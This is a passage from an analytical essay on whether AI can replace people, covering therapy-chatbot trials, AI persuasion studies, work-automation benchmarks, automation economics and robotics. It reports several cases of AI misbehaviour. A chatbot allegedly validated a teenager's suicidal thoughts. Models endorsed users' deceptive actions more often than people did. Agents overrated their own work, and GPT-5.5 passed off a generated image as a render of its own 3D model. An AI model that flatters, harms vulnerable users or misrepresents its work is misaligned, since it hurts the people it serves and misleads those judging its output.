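Other trials used different comparison groups. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found short-term improvements in depression but mixed results for anxiety. The earliest of these trials tested Woebot, a chatbot that followed prepared scripts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a scripted Woebot with one that used generative AI. Kuta, Novak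 and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone.

| Chatbot | Comparison group | What a better result for the chatbot would show |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Students who received only information | It helps more than reading about the problem |
| Therabot | Waiting list | It helps more than waiting |
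| Woebot with generative AI | Scripted Woebot | Generative AI improves the product |
| Kuta and colleagues' therapy chatbot | ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone | Designing a chatbot for therapy adds something |

None of these comparisons involves a therapist. A chatbot could reduce symptoms by eight points, compared with four for people on a waiting list, and still be much worse than a therapist, who might reduce them by twelve.

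Comparing two treatments that both work also takes a much larger trial than comparing one treatment with none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. For a large difference of 0.8, which one might find between a good treatment and a waiting list, 25 people per group are enough. If a chatbot and a therapist differ by only 0.2, each group needs about 400.

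### Harm and excessive agreement

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that users of Replika, an AI companion app, have long complained that it can be abusive and obsessed with sex.

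Neither such cases nor trials as small as Therabot's can show how often chatbots harm people. If 100 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, even a far lower rate would mean serious harm to many people. Human therapists also harm some clients, so a fair comparison would need both rates.

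Excessive agreement is harder to notice, because users like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one of their experiments, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

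This finding weakens the comparisons of written replies, because judges in those comparisons gave the highest scores to replies that validated the writer's feelings. Validation is often right for someone who has just been bereaved, but it may be wrong for someone who is about to stop speaking to his sister over a misunderstanding. A good counsellor would sometimes tell clients things they didn't enjoy hearing. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, which may be making the models more likely to validate people when they shouldn't.

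AI that comforts people may also affect how they treat one another. Shastry and Gray (2026), in *Go Cry to Gpt*, report four experiments in which people who saw AI as capable of empathy became more willing to leave comforting to ChatGPT and spent less time comforting others. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes experiments suggesting that people who interact with emotionally skilled machines may come to see other humans as less human. Both findings come from short experiments, and finding out whether the effects last would take years of observation. If they do last, people could get less support from their friends even if chatbots help each person who uses them.

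### Feeling with someone

*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, recommends dividing empathy into parts and asking which ones AI can reproduce. It suggests that physical presence and shared vulnerability may remain uniquely human. But it also describes what the psychologist Desmond Ong and his colleagues call the "AI advantage", which includes being available at two in the morning.

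None of the results so far depends on whether the model feels anything. Like Diderot's actors, models can evidently express concern convincingly whether or not they feel it. But if the man who cleared out his mother's flat wants someone to be sad with him, a better-worded reply can't replace that.

*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) suggests a more practical reason for wanting real feeling. Empathy takes effort, so it is evidence that the person will help again. A friend who listens for two hours on a bad night will probably also come to the funeral. An AI's patience takes no effort, so it predicts much less about future help beyond more of the same patience. People do seem to want something that ratings of the text don't measure. In studies described in *The AI empathy paradox*, participants chose to hear from a human 57% to 62% of the time,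 yet rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic.

### Persuading people

Persuasion is easier to measure than comfort, because researchers can ask people's opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading language models with several groups of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint first posted in June and since revised. The studies covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

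In three of the four studies, the topic was a British policy proposal. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

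| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament started with 1,154 online workers, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. No human persuader had an individual estimate higher than the AI average.

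The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching reduced the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. (These figures compare each group with the AI in its own study, which is why the first differs from the 4.6 in the table.)

The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. Normally the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54, so its usual lead seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and across the groups the number of claims correlated closely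 with how far opinions moved.

Speed is a real advantage, and it should count when judging whether machines can do things better. Matching coached world-class debaters on equal terms is also a significant achievement. But the result is little evidence that the AI won by understanding people more deeply. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Someone who thinks good persuasion should leave people better informed would therefore judge this contest differently.

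In the fourth study, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of about 15p is more reliable, with an interval of 11p to 18p. The firm had earlier raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Asking people for that much of their own money may be quite a different task from asking for part of a bonus.

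Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months.

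### Whether the contests are fair

Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett argued in the Guardian in February 2025 that contests in which AI beats humans at empathy are rigged. *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) describes a later talk in which she made the objection more generally. Psychologists often study people through computer tasks that are decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied, or "DEAD". For example, a researcher might measure generosity by giving someone $10 and asking how much they want to share with an anonymous stranger. Crockett thinks this captures only a sliver of human generosity, and that matching people on many such tasks doesn't amount to matching human cognition.

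The objection applies strongly to the comparison with crisis responders, who had to write a single reply to a stranger instead of talking to a caller. It also applies to the canvassers, who normally meet people face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders and participants were strangers to each other, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

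Crockett also argues that researchers came to believe computers could surpass every human ability because they had focused on the ways minds resemble computers. That might explain the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Typed conversations with strangers are a real part of human life. Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and letters have comforted people for centuries. A machine that does better in writing has surpassed people at something they actually do, even if not at everything. Unrepresentative tests also don't show that people would win representative ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and another study in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings make it less likely that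 human persuaders would regain their lead just by speaking aloud. They are weak evidence about comforting people in grief, who may mostly need attentive listening.

A fairer test of comfort would randomly assign recently bereaved people to six months of weekly conversations with a counsellor in the same room, a counsellor on a video call, or an AI that spoke and listened on a similar call. Comparing the two groups with counsellors would show how much physical presence matters. Comparing the video counsellors with the AI would show how much difference a human counsellor makes when neither is in the room. The trial would need dozens of counsellors, so that the result did not depend on a few unusually good or bad ones.

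Interviewers who did not know which treatment each participant had received could assess them a year later. They would need to ask about sleep, work and friendships as well as grief, because someone might enjoy every session and still withdraw from other people. The participants would know whether they were talking to a machine, since it would be hard to justify deceiving bereaved people for months. The result would therefore reflect both the AI's skill and people's attitudes to AI. That is the relevant measure for deciding whether the AI could replace a counsellor, because real clients would also know.

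Six months of conversation would give the counsellor and the AI some shared history with each participant, but researchers cannot randomly assign anyone a sister or an old friend. They could give the AI a long record of the participant's life, much as Park and colleagues gave a model two-hour interviews, and compare its support with a close friend's. The friend may have known the person who died, and could talk about things nobody had told the AI.

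## What replacing a person in a whole job would require

A counsellor does a lot of work besides talking to clients. She writes up notes, remembers what clients told her months earlier, notices when one has stopped turning up, and decides whom on the waiting list to see first. A machine that beat her in every test of conversation still couldn't replace her unless it could do this other work too.

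In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test of conversation with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He also wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn any of these jobs, instead of a separate program for each. Because the work only has to be acceptable, his standard is lower in that respect than the popular claim that AI will surpass humans, but the machine must still do the whole job.

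### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 necessary steps and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, the machine would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Few people are that accurate either. They get through long jobs because they notice most of their mistakes and put them right. If a worker gets a step right at the first attempt with probability *p*, and repairs a fraction *c* of the errors, the chance of completing all *n* steps correctly is

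[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]^*n*

The table shows the result for 100 steps at 99% accuracy.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that the whole job is right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer errors. But checking can also introduce new errors. If the worker repairs 90% of its errors but also spoils 1% of the steps it got right, its chance of finishing the whole job correctly is about 33%, slightly worse than with no checking.

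Errors often share a cause, such as a misread brief. In the extreme case, a machine that gets 99% of steps right could do 99% of jobs perfectly and get every step of the rest wrong. That is far better than 37%, but these errors are harder to repair, because a worker who has misread the brief will check the work against the same misreading.

Current AI systems benefit from having their work checked. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests in which AI agents, models that can use software and take many steps on their own, worked on real freelance projects. The agents tended to overrate their work. The testers got better results by adding a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision.

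AI judges are still much too lenient. The center built one to decide whether a client would accept a piece of work and tuned it on older models. It then passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. So people had rejected at least 65% of the work that the judge passed. Judging a project requires opening it in professional software and using that software competently, which current agents do poorly. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model, a substitution that a judge would notice only by opening the model.

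### Two lists of abilities

Two groups of researchers have listed the mental abilities a system would need to match a person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score it on ten abilities worth 10 points each.

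GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, and 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows. It got 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. These scores are more than a year old. Assessors have to mark many of the tasks by hand, so new models aren't scored automatically.

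Because the score is a sum, a system could reach 90 without remembering anything from one day to the next. Such a system would be useless in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a list from Google DeepMind that also has ten entries, though rather different ones. Eight are basic abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Knowledge and mathematics have no separate entries. The list leaves out speed, which is to be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

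Burnell and colleagues propose scoring an AI system on each ability separately, by the percentage of adults it outperforms in a representative sample with at least a secondary education. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one ability will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Separate scores are therefore better than a total for judging whether a system could do a whole job. But they give such scores only for hypothetical systems, and they say that existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

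The table compares what a job usually requires with the nearest entries in each list.

| Requirement of a job | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Long-term storage and retrieval | Memory |
| Learning on the job | Part of long-term storage | Learning |
| Long unsupervised work | Planning, under reasoning | Executive functions, attention |
| Knowing when to ask | No close equivalent | Metacognition |
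| Setting goals | Planning towards a given goal | Executive functions, in part |
| Working with colleagues | Theory of mind, under reasoning | Social cognition |
| Acceptable cost | Absent | Absent |

The DeepMind list covers more of what an employer would ask about, but only the older list has scores. Researchers therefore have the fewest measurements of the abilities that most distinguish an employee from someone who is very good at exams.

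### Memory and learning on the job

Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term storage by asking, for example, whether a system keeps following a user's corrections without a reminder, or can carry out a procedure it was taught earlier, both of which a new employee does within a week.

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed after release. Anything it learns at work has to be kept in its context, which is the text it can take in at once, or in notes that software saves and shows it later. Some models have a context of about a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. An employee who reads, writes and hears 10,000 words a day would reach that limit in 75 working days. After that, some of the text has to be left out, and it is hard to predict which remarks will matter months later.

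The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models' inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle to using them as employees. He compared training them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next pupil, who has never played. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn an instrument by practising and adjusting.

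Much office knowledge, such as the finance director's dislike of pie charts, can be recorded in a note more easily than saxophone technique can. Models can also learn quickly within a single session, as GPT-6 Astra did with the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Its score varied with the harness, which suggests that better software around a model can make up for part of what the model lacks. But a puzzle game is far shorter than a year in an office, and an office's rules can change when someone new joins the board.

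A machine that learned slowly could still have an advantage over people. Every new employee has to learn how the office works from the beginning, but a company could copy one system's notes to a thousand others overnight. Even if a system needed fifty corrections where a person needs two, it might still be cheaper to train, as long as it retained those corrections.

### Long work without supervision

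METR's time horizons, which grade software tasks by how long they take a human expert, are the best-known measure of how much a model can do on its own. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes an expert a time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

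METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% after fixing a problem in its analysis, but this did not change the general picture. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR gave an early version of Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

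The measure stopped giving precise results at about that point. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the task length at which it would fail half the time is outside the range of the data, and small changes in the fitted curve change the estimate a lot. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At the earlier pace, a model would go from 16 hours to a 160-hour working month in about ten months, but checking that would require many tasks that take experts weeks, which are expensive to design and time.

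A long 50% horizon is also weak evidence of reliability. The early Mythos model's 80% horizon was only about three hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the formula predicts 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolates the curve well beyond where it can be trusted, but it gives some idea of how far a model that often succeeds at two-day tasks may be from one that can do them unsupervised.

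The horizons apply to software and may not carry over to other work. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on the projects that took people longest. In minutes, they could finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do fairly quickly.

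AI has completed some very long tasks successfully. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly a thousand. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a program can verify every step. Because the program can catch nearly all errors, they don't accumulate even over an enormous number of steps. Few jobs have such a reliable check. A counsellor who misjudges a client, for example, may not find out for months, if ever.

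### Asking, choosing goals and working with people

Whether an agent should ask a question depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose an agent is 95% sure what a client wants, a wrong guess would waste ten hours, and asking would take ten minutes. Guessing would lose half an hour on average (5% of ten hours), so the agent should ask. If it were 99% sure, guessing would lose six minutes on average, so it should carry on without asking. An agent that is 99% sure when it has only a 95% chance of being right will ask too rarely, which is why metacognition matters so much at work.

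HiL-Bench, a benchmark from Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, scores agents on recognising missing information and asking targeted questions about it. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra third with 65.32. Developers can evidently train and measure an agent's ability to know when to ask. In a real office, though, nobody has planted the gaps in advance, and the person with the answer may be unavailable.

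Choosing what to work on is harder to test, because a test normally supplies the goal. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) count forming objectives as part of goal-directed behaviour, along with understanding and achieving them. A junior employee may only need to understand and achieve objectives, but the head of a school also has to form them, such as when she decides for herself whether to replace the reading scheme this year.

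Research is a useful test because part of the job is deciding which experiments are worth doing and what they show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 attempted the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

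Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be reluctant to accept someone else's answer to their own question. Both models also have successors. Still, the agents evidently had no trouble producing working code, so they lacked something else that the authors required of research. METR's software tasks probably wouldn't reveal that weakness, because a program can often mark the answer.

There is less evidence about how well AI works with colleagues. AI systems write persuasive and comforting messages to strangers, but colleagues have known one another for years, remember broken promises, and sometimes say yes when they mean no. They also need to predict what the AI will do. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go. Anthropic claims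 that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, but those agents, unlike human colleagues, don't have careers to protect.

### Whole projects for paying clients

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to measure how often an AI agent can complete a whole piece of paid work. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files, the work the freelancer delivered, and its price. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voice-over. Another wanted a 3D model of their engagement ring with a different stone.

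In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The evaluators know which version is the professional's, so they could be biased against the machine's work.

| Published | Best agent | Projects accepted |
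|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2, as reported by Anthropic | 41.3% |

At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. The poor-quality work often looked amateurish or childlike. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertising images, report writing and data retrieval.

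The last row of the table needs more caution than the others. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, took the 41.3% figure from Anthropic. It appears in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but without any indication of who ran the test. The scores there for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 match those on the Scale Labs leaderboard for October, which suggests that Anthropic used the same benchmark and standard. But that leaderboard is older than Fable 5.2, so the new score remains the developer's own claim. If it is right, the rise is far too large to be chance, since the score nearly doubled and the sampling error with 240 projects is about six percentage points either way.

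Some of the earlier rise in scores came from better working conditions rather than better models. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It also supplied more than 30 professional applications and added the second agent that criticised the work. An employer could do all of this too, so the higher scores are the relevant ones for judging whether AI could replace a worker.

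Even a perfect score on Scale Labs' test would not show that a machine could do a freelancer's whole job, because the test leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, physical labour or a long wait for results. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree a price, clarify vague requests and persuade people to pay.

### Why GDPval gave such a different picture

In September 2025, a month before the RLI appeared, OpenAI released *GDPval*, a benchmark that made AI look much closer to professional standard. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9%. On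 the RLI, GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of projects at its better setting.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals based on their jobs | Projects that freelancers had sold |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, software |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges know which work is human | No | Yes |
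| GPT-5.2's result | 70.9% won or tied | 2.5% accepted |

Both benchmarks measure roughly whether the machine's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the definition of success can't explain most of the gap. The type of work probably matters most. Language models are far better at writing a legal memo than at building a 3D model that looks right from every side. Project length seems to matter less, since success on the RLI didn't fall as projects got longer.

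A project with many parts also gives an agent more ways to fail. If a client needs ten files and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. A judge comparing two reports may forgive a weak paragraph, but a client can't use a video that stops halfway through.

GDPval also supplies most of the context that an employee would have to find. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI gave it shorter instructions that omitted more of this context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could take over a profession.

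Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% against the marking scheme. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

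One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and Epoch's staff were judging whether a machine could do their own jobs. But they know better than an outside evaluator what usable work looks like there. A score of 65% is also hard to translate into savings. If an assistant leaves a third of each task undone and the manager doesn't know which third, the manager may have to check all of it.

### What the work costs

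A machine that does a job perfectly is not a practical replacement for a person if it costs far more. Freelancers earned a median of $200 and an average of $632.60 per RLI project. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 at a 15.8% acceptance rate, or about $360 at 41.3%. These are upper limits on the model's cost, because most projects finished within the budget, but they exclude the wages of whoever has to sort the acceptable work from the rest.

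OpenAI's comparison for GDPval looks much more favourable to machines. OpenAI found that models did the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than the experts, but it counted only the models' running time and charges, not the time and money needed to check the work, correct it and fit it into a business.

Prices are also falling. Anthropic charges $8 per million pieces of text that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, 20% less than for Fable 5.1. Doubling the success rate would halve the cost of each accepted project even if prices stayed the same, so cost seems a less lasting obstacle than memory or judgement.

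### The last tasks a machine can't do

Economists have reason to expect the remaining human tasks to matter a lot. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer described production as a chain of tasks in which a failure at one can destroy the value of all the others. He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply a related idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When tasks can't easily replace one another, the essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth, however good machines become at the others.

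If a machine can do 36 hours of a 40-hour job instantly and at no cost, the employee still has to do the other four, so she can do at most ten times as much as before. Making the machine a thousand times better at those 36 hours of work doesn't raise that limit. If it learns two of the remaining four hours, the limit doubles to twenty times, and if it learns all four, her time no longer limits the work. Automating the last few tasks is therefore worth more than automating the many before them, and a machine that does 95% of a job may be much less valuable than one that does all of it.

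Having to check the machine's work lowers this limit. If reviewing the 36 hours of work it took over takes her a quarter as long as doing it herself, she spends nine hours reviewing and four on her own tasks, so her output rises only about threefold.

According to this argument, there is a limit to how much the machine can add, but some workers can still lose their jobs. If one accountant using the machine can do the work of ten, and clients want only twice as much accounting, eight of the ten lose their jobs, even though the machine hasn't taken over everything any of them did.

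Jobs can also change to suit the machine. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how factories at first replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout, in which shafts and belts drove every machine from one source. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Similarly, a company might have clients fill in a detailed form so that an AI agent doesn't have to interpret vague requests. It could also keep one person legally responsible for the work of many agents.

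Some reorganisation of work has begun. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work for people, and larger budgets for AI-related projects could coexist with fewer projects of other kinds. Still, the findings are consistent with clients changing what jobs include instead of handing whole jobs to AI.

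The set of leftover tasks may also shrink on its own. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks, and found that AI has mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in a narrow set. If that continues, no small group of tasks should stay far behind the others for long. But the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could take on, so it leaves out many of the tasks that would be automated last. Some survey respondents may have had those tasks in mind, which may partly explain why the surveys put full automation of labour (FAOL) so much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

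Reorganising work can remove the need for a machine to do a task. In 1910 a grocer's assistant stood behind a counter, fetched what each customer asked for, weighed it and wrapped it. Self-service shops, which spread after Piggly Wiggly opened in Memphis in 1916, had customers fetch things themselves, and factories packed the goods in advance. Most of those assistants' jobs disappeared, though no machine could do what the assistants did.

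## Physical work and the need for a body

Much of the manual work a grocer's assistant did in 1910 is still hard for a robot. The claim that AI will surpass humans at everything covers this work too, along with a nurse turning a patient in bed without pulling out the drip, a plumber feeling whether a thread has caught, a surgeon tying a knot in wet tissue, a dancer catching a partner, and anyone cooking supper in an unfamiliar kitchen.

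Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including those of the Forecasting Research Institute and of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical work. That choice is defensible, because a paralysed person may reason as well as anybody, and giving a model an exam costs far less than giving it a body. But a system could then count as AGI without being able to change a wound dressing, so the arrival of AGI would not establish that AI surpasses humans at everything.

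### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot*, a paper he wrote in the early 1990s, gives examples from robotics research. In the early 1970s, teams at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but roboticists could build only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

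Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. He argued that people are not very good at it, but that this was hard to notice before computers because nothing else did it better.

Age alone can't fully explain the paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He adds that natural selection must also have strongly favored improvement. He says the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed ordinary ones, and nearly everyone can pick up a cup. On his account, machines should write novels and compose music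 before they replace plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

Moravec expected robots to catch up with humans as computers got faster. He estimated that ten trillion calculations a second would match a whole brain, and he thought the robots of about 2000 to 2010 would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Erdil's estimate for the brain is 10 to 1,000 times higher, but a single modern AI chip can roughly match even that. Robots still can't cook gourmet meals, so something other than computing power must be holding them back.

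### The missing record of touch and force

The most common explanation now for why robots lag behind language models is a lack of training data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) says that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train a large model on text and images. A robot instead needs video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such collection he knew of held about one year's worth and had taken nearly a year to gather. He concludes that, at that rate, a comparable robot model is 100,000 years away.

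That projection assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the amount gathered each year doubled, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. If it grew tenfold each year, the total would pass that mark in the sixth. Also, no one has shown that robots need as much data as language models do.

However, more data of the same kind might not be enough. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots are learning from the wrong data. He observes that engineers could record and transmit speech, pictures and text long before anyone trained a neural network on them, but nobody has developed a comparable technology for touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip.

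Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with anaesthetic, and she fumbles, drops matches, and takes four times as long. Brooks rightly concludes that dexterity depends heavily on touch. But she still lit the match, using her sight and the remaining feeling in her hand. A robot with poor touch might therefore be able to do many jobs slowly. That slowness would matter more to an employer than to someone asking whether a machine can do the job at all.

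Practice is also slow. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, but a robot learning to stack cups is limited by how fast real cups can be moved. Someone has to put the cups back after each attempt, and failed attempts can break them.

### How robots learn to move

Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically build one in these steps.

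1. They start with a model that has already learned from text and images, so it can tell a mug from a bowl.
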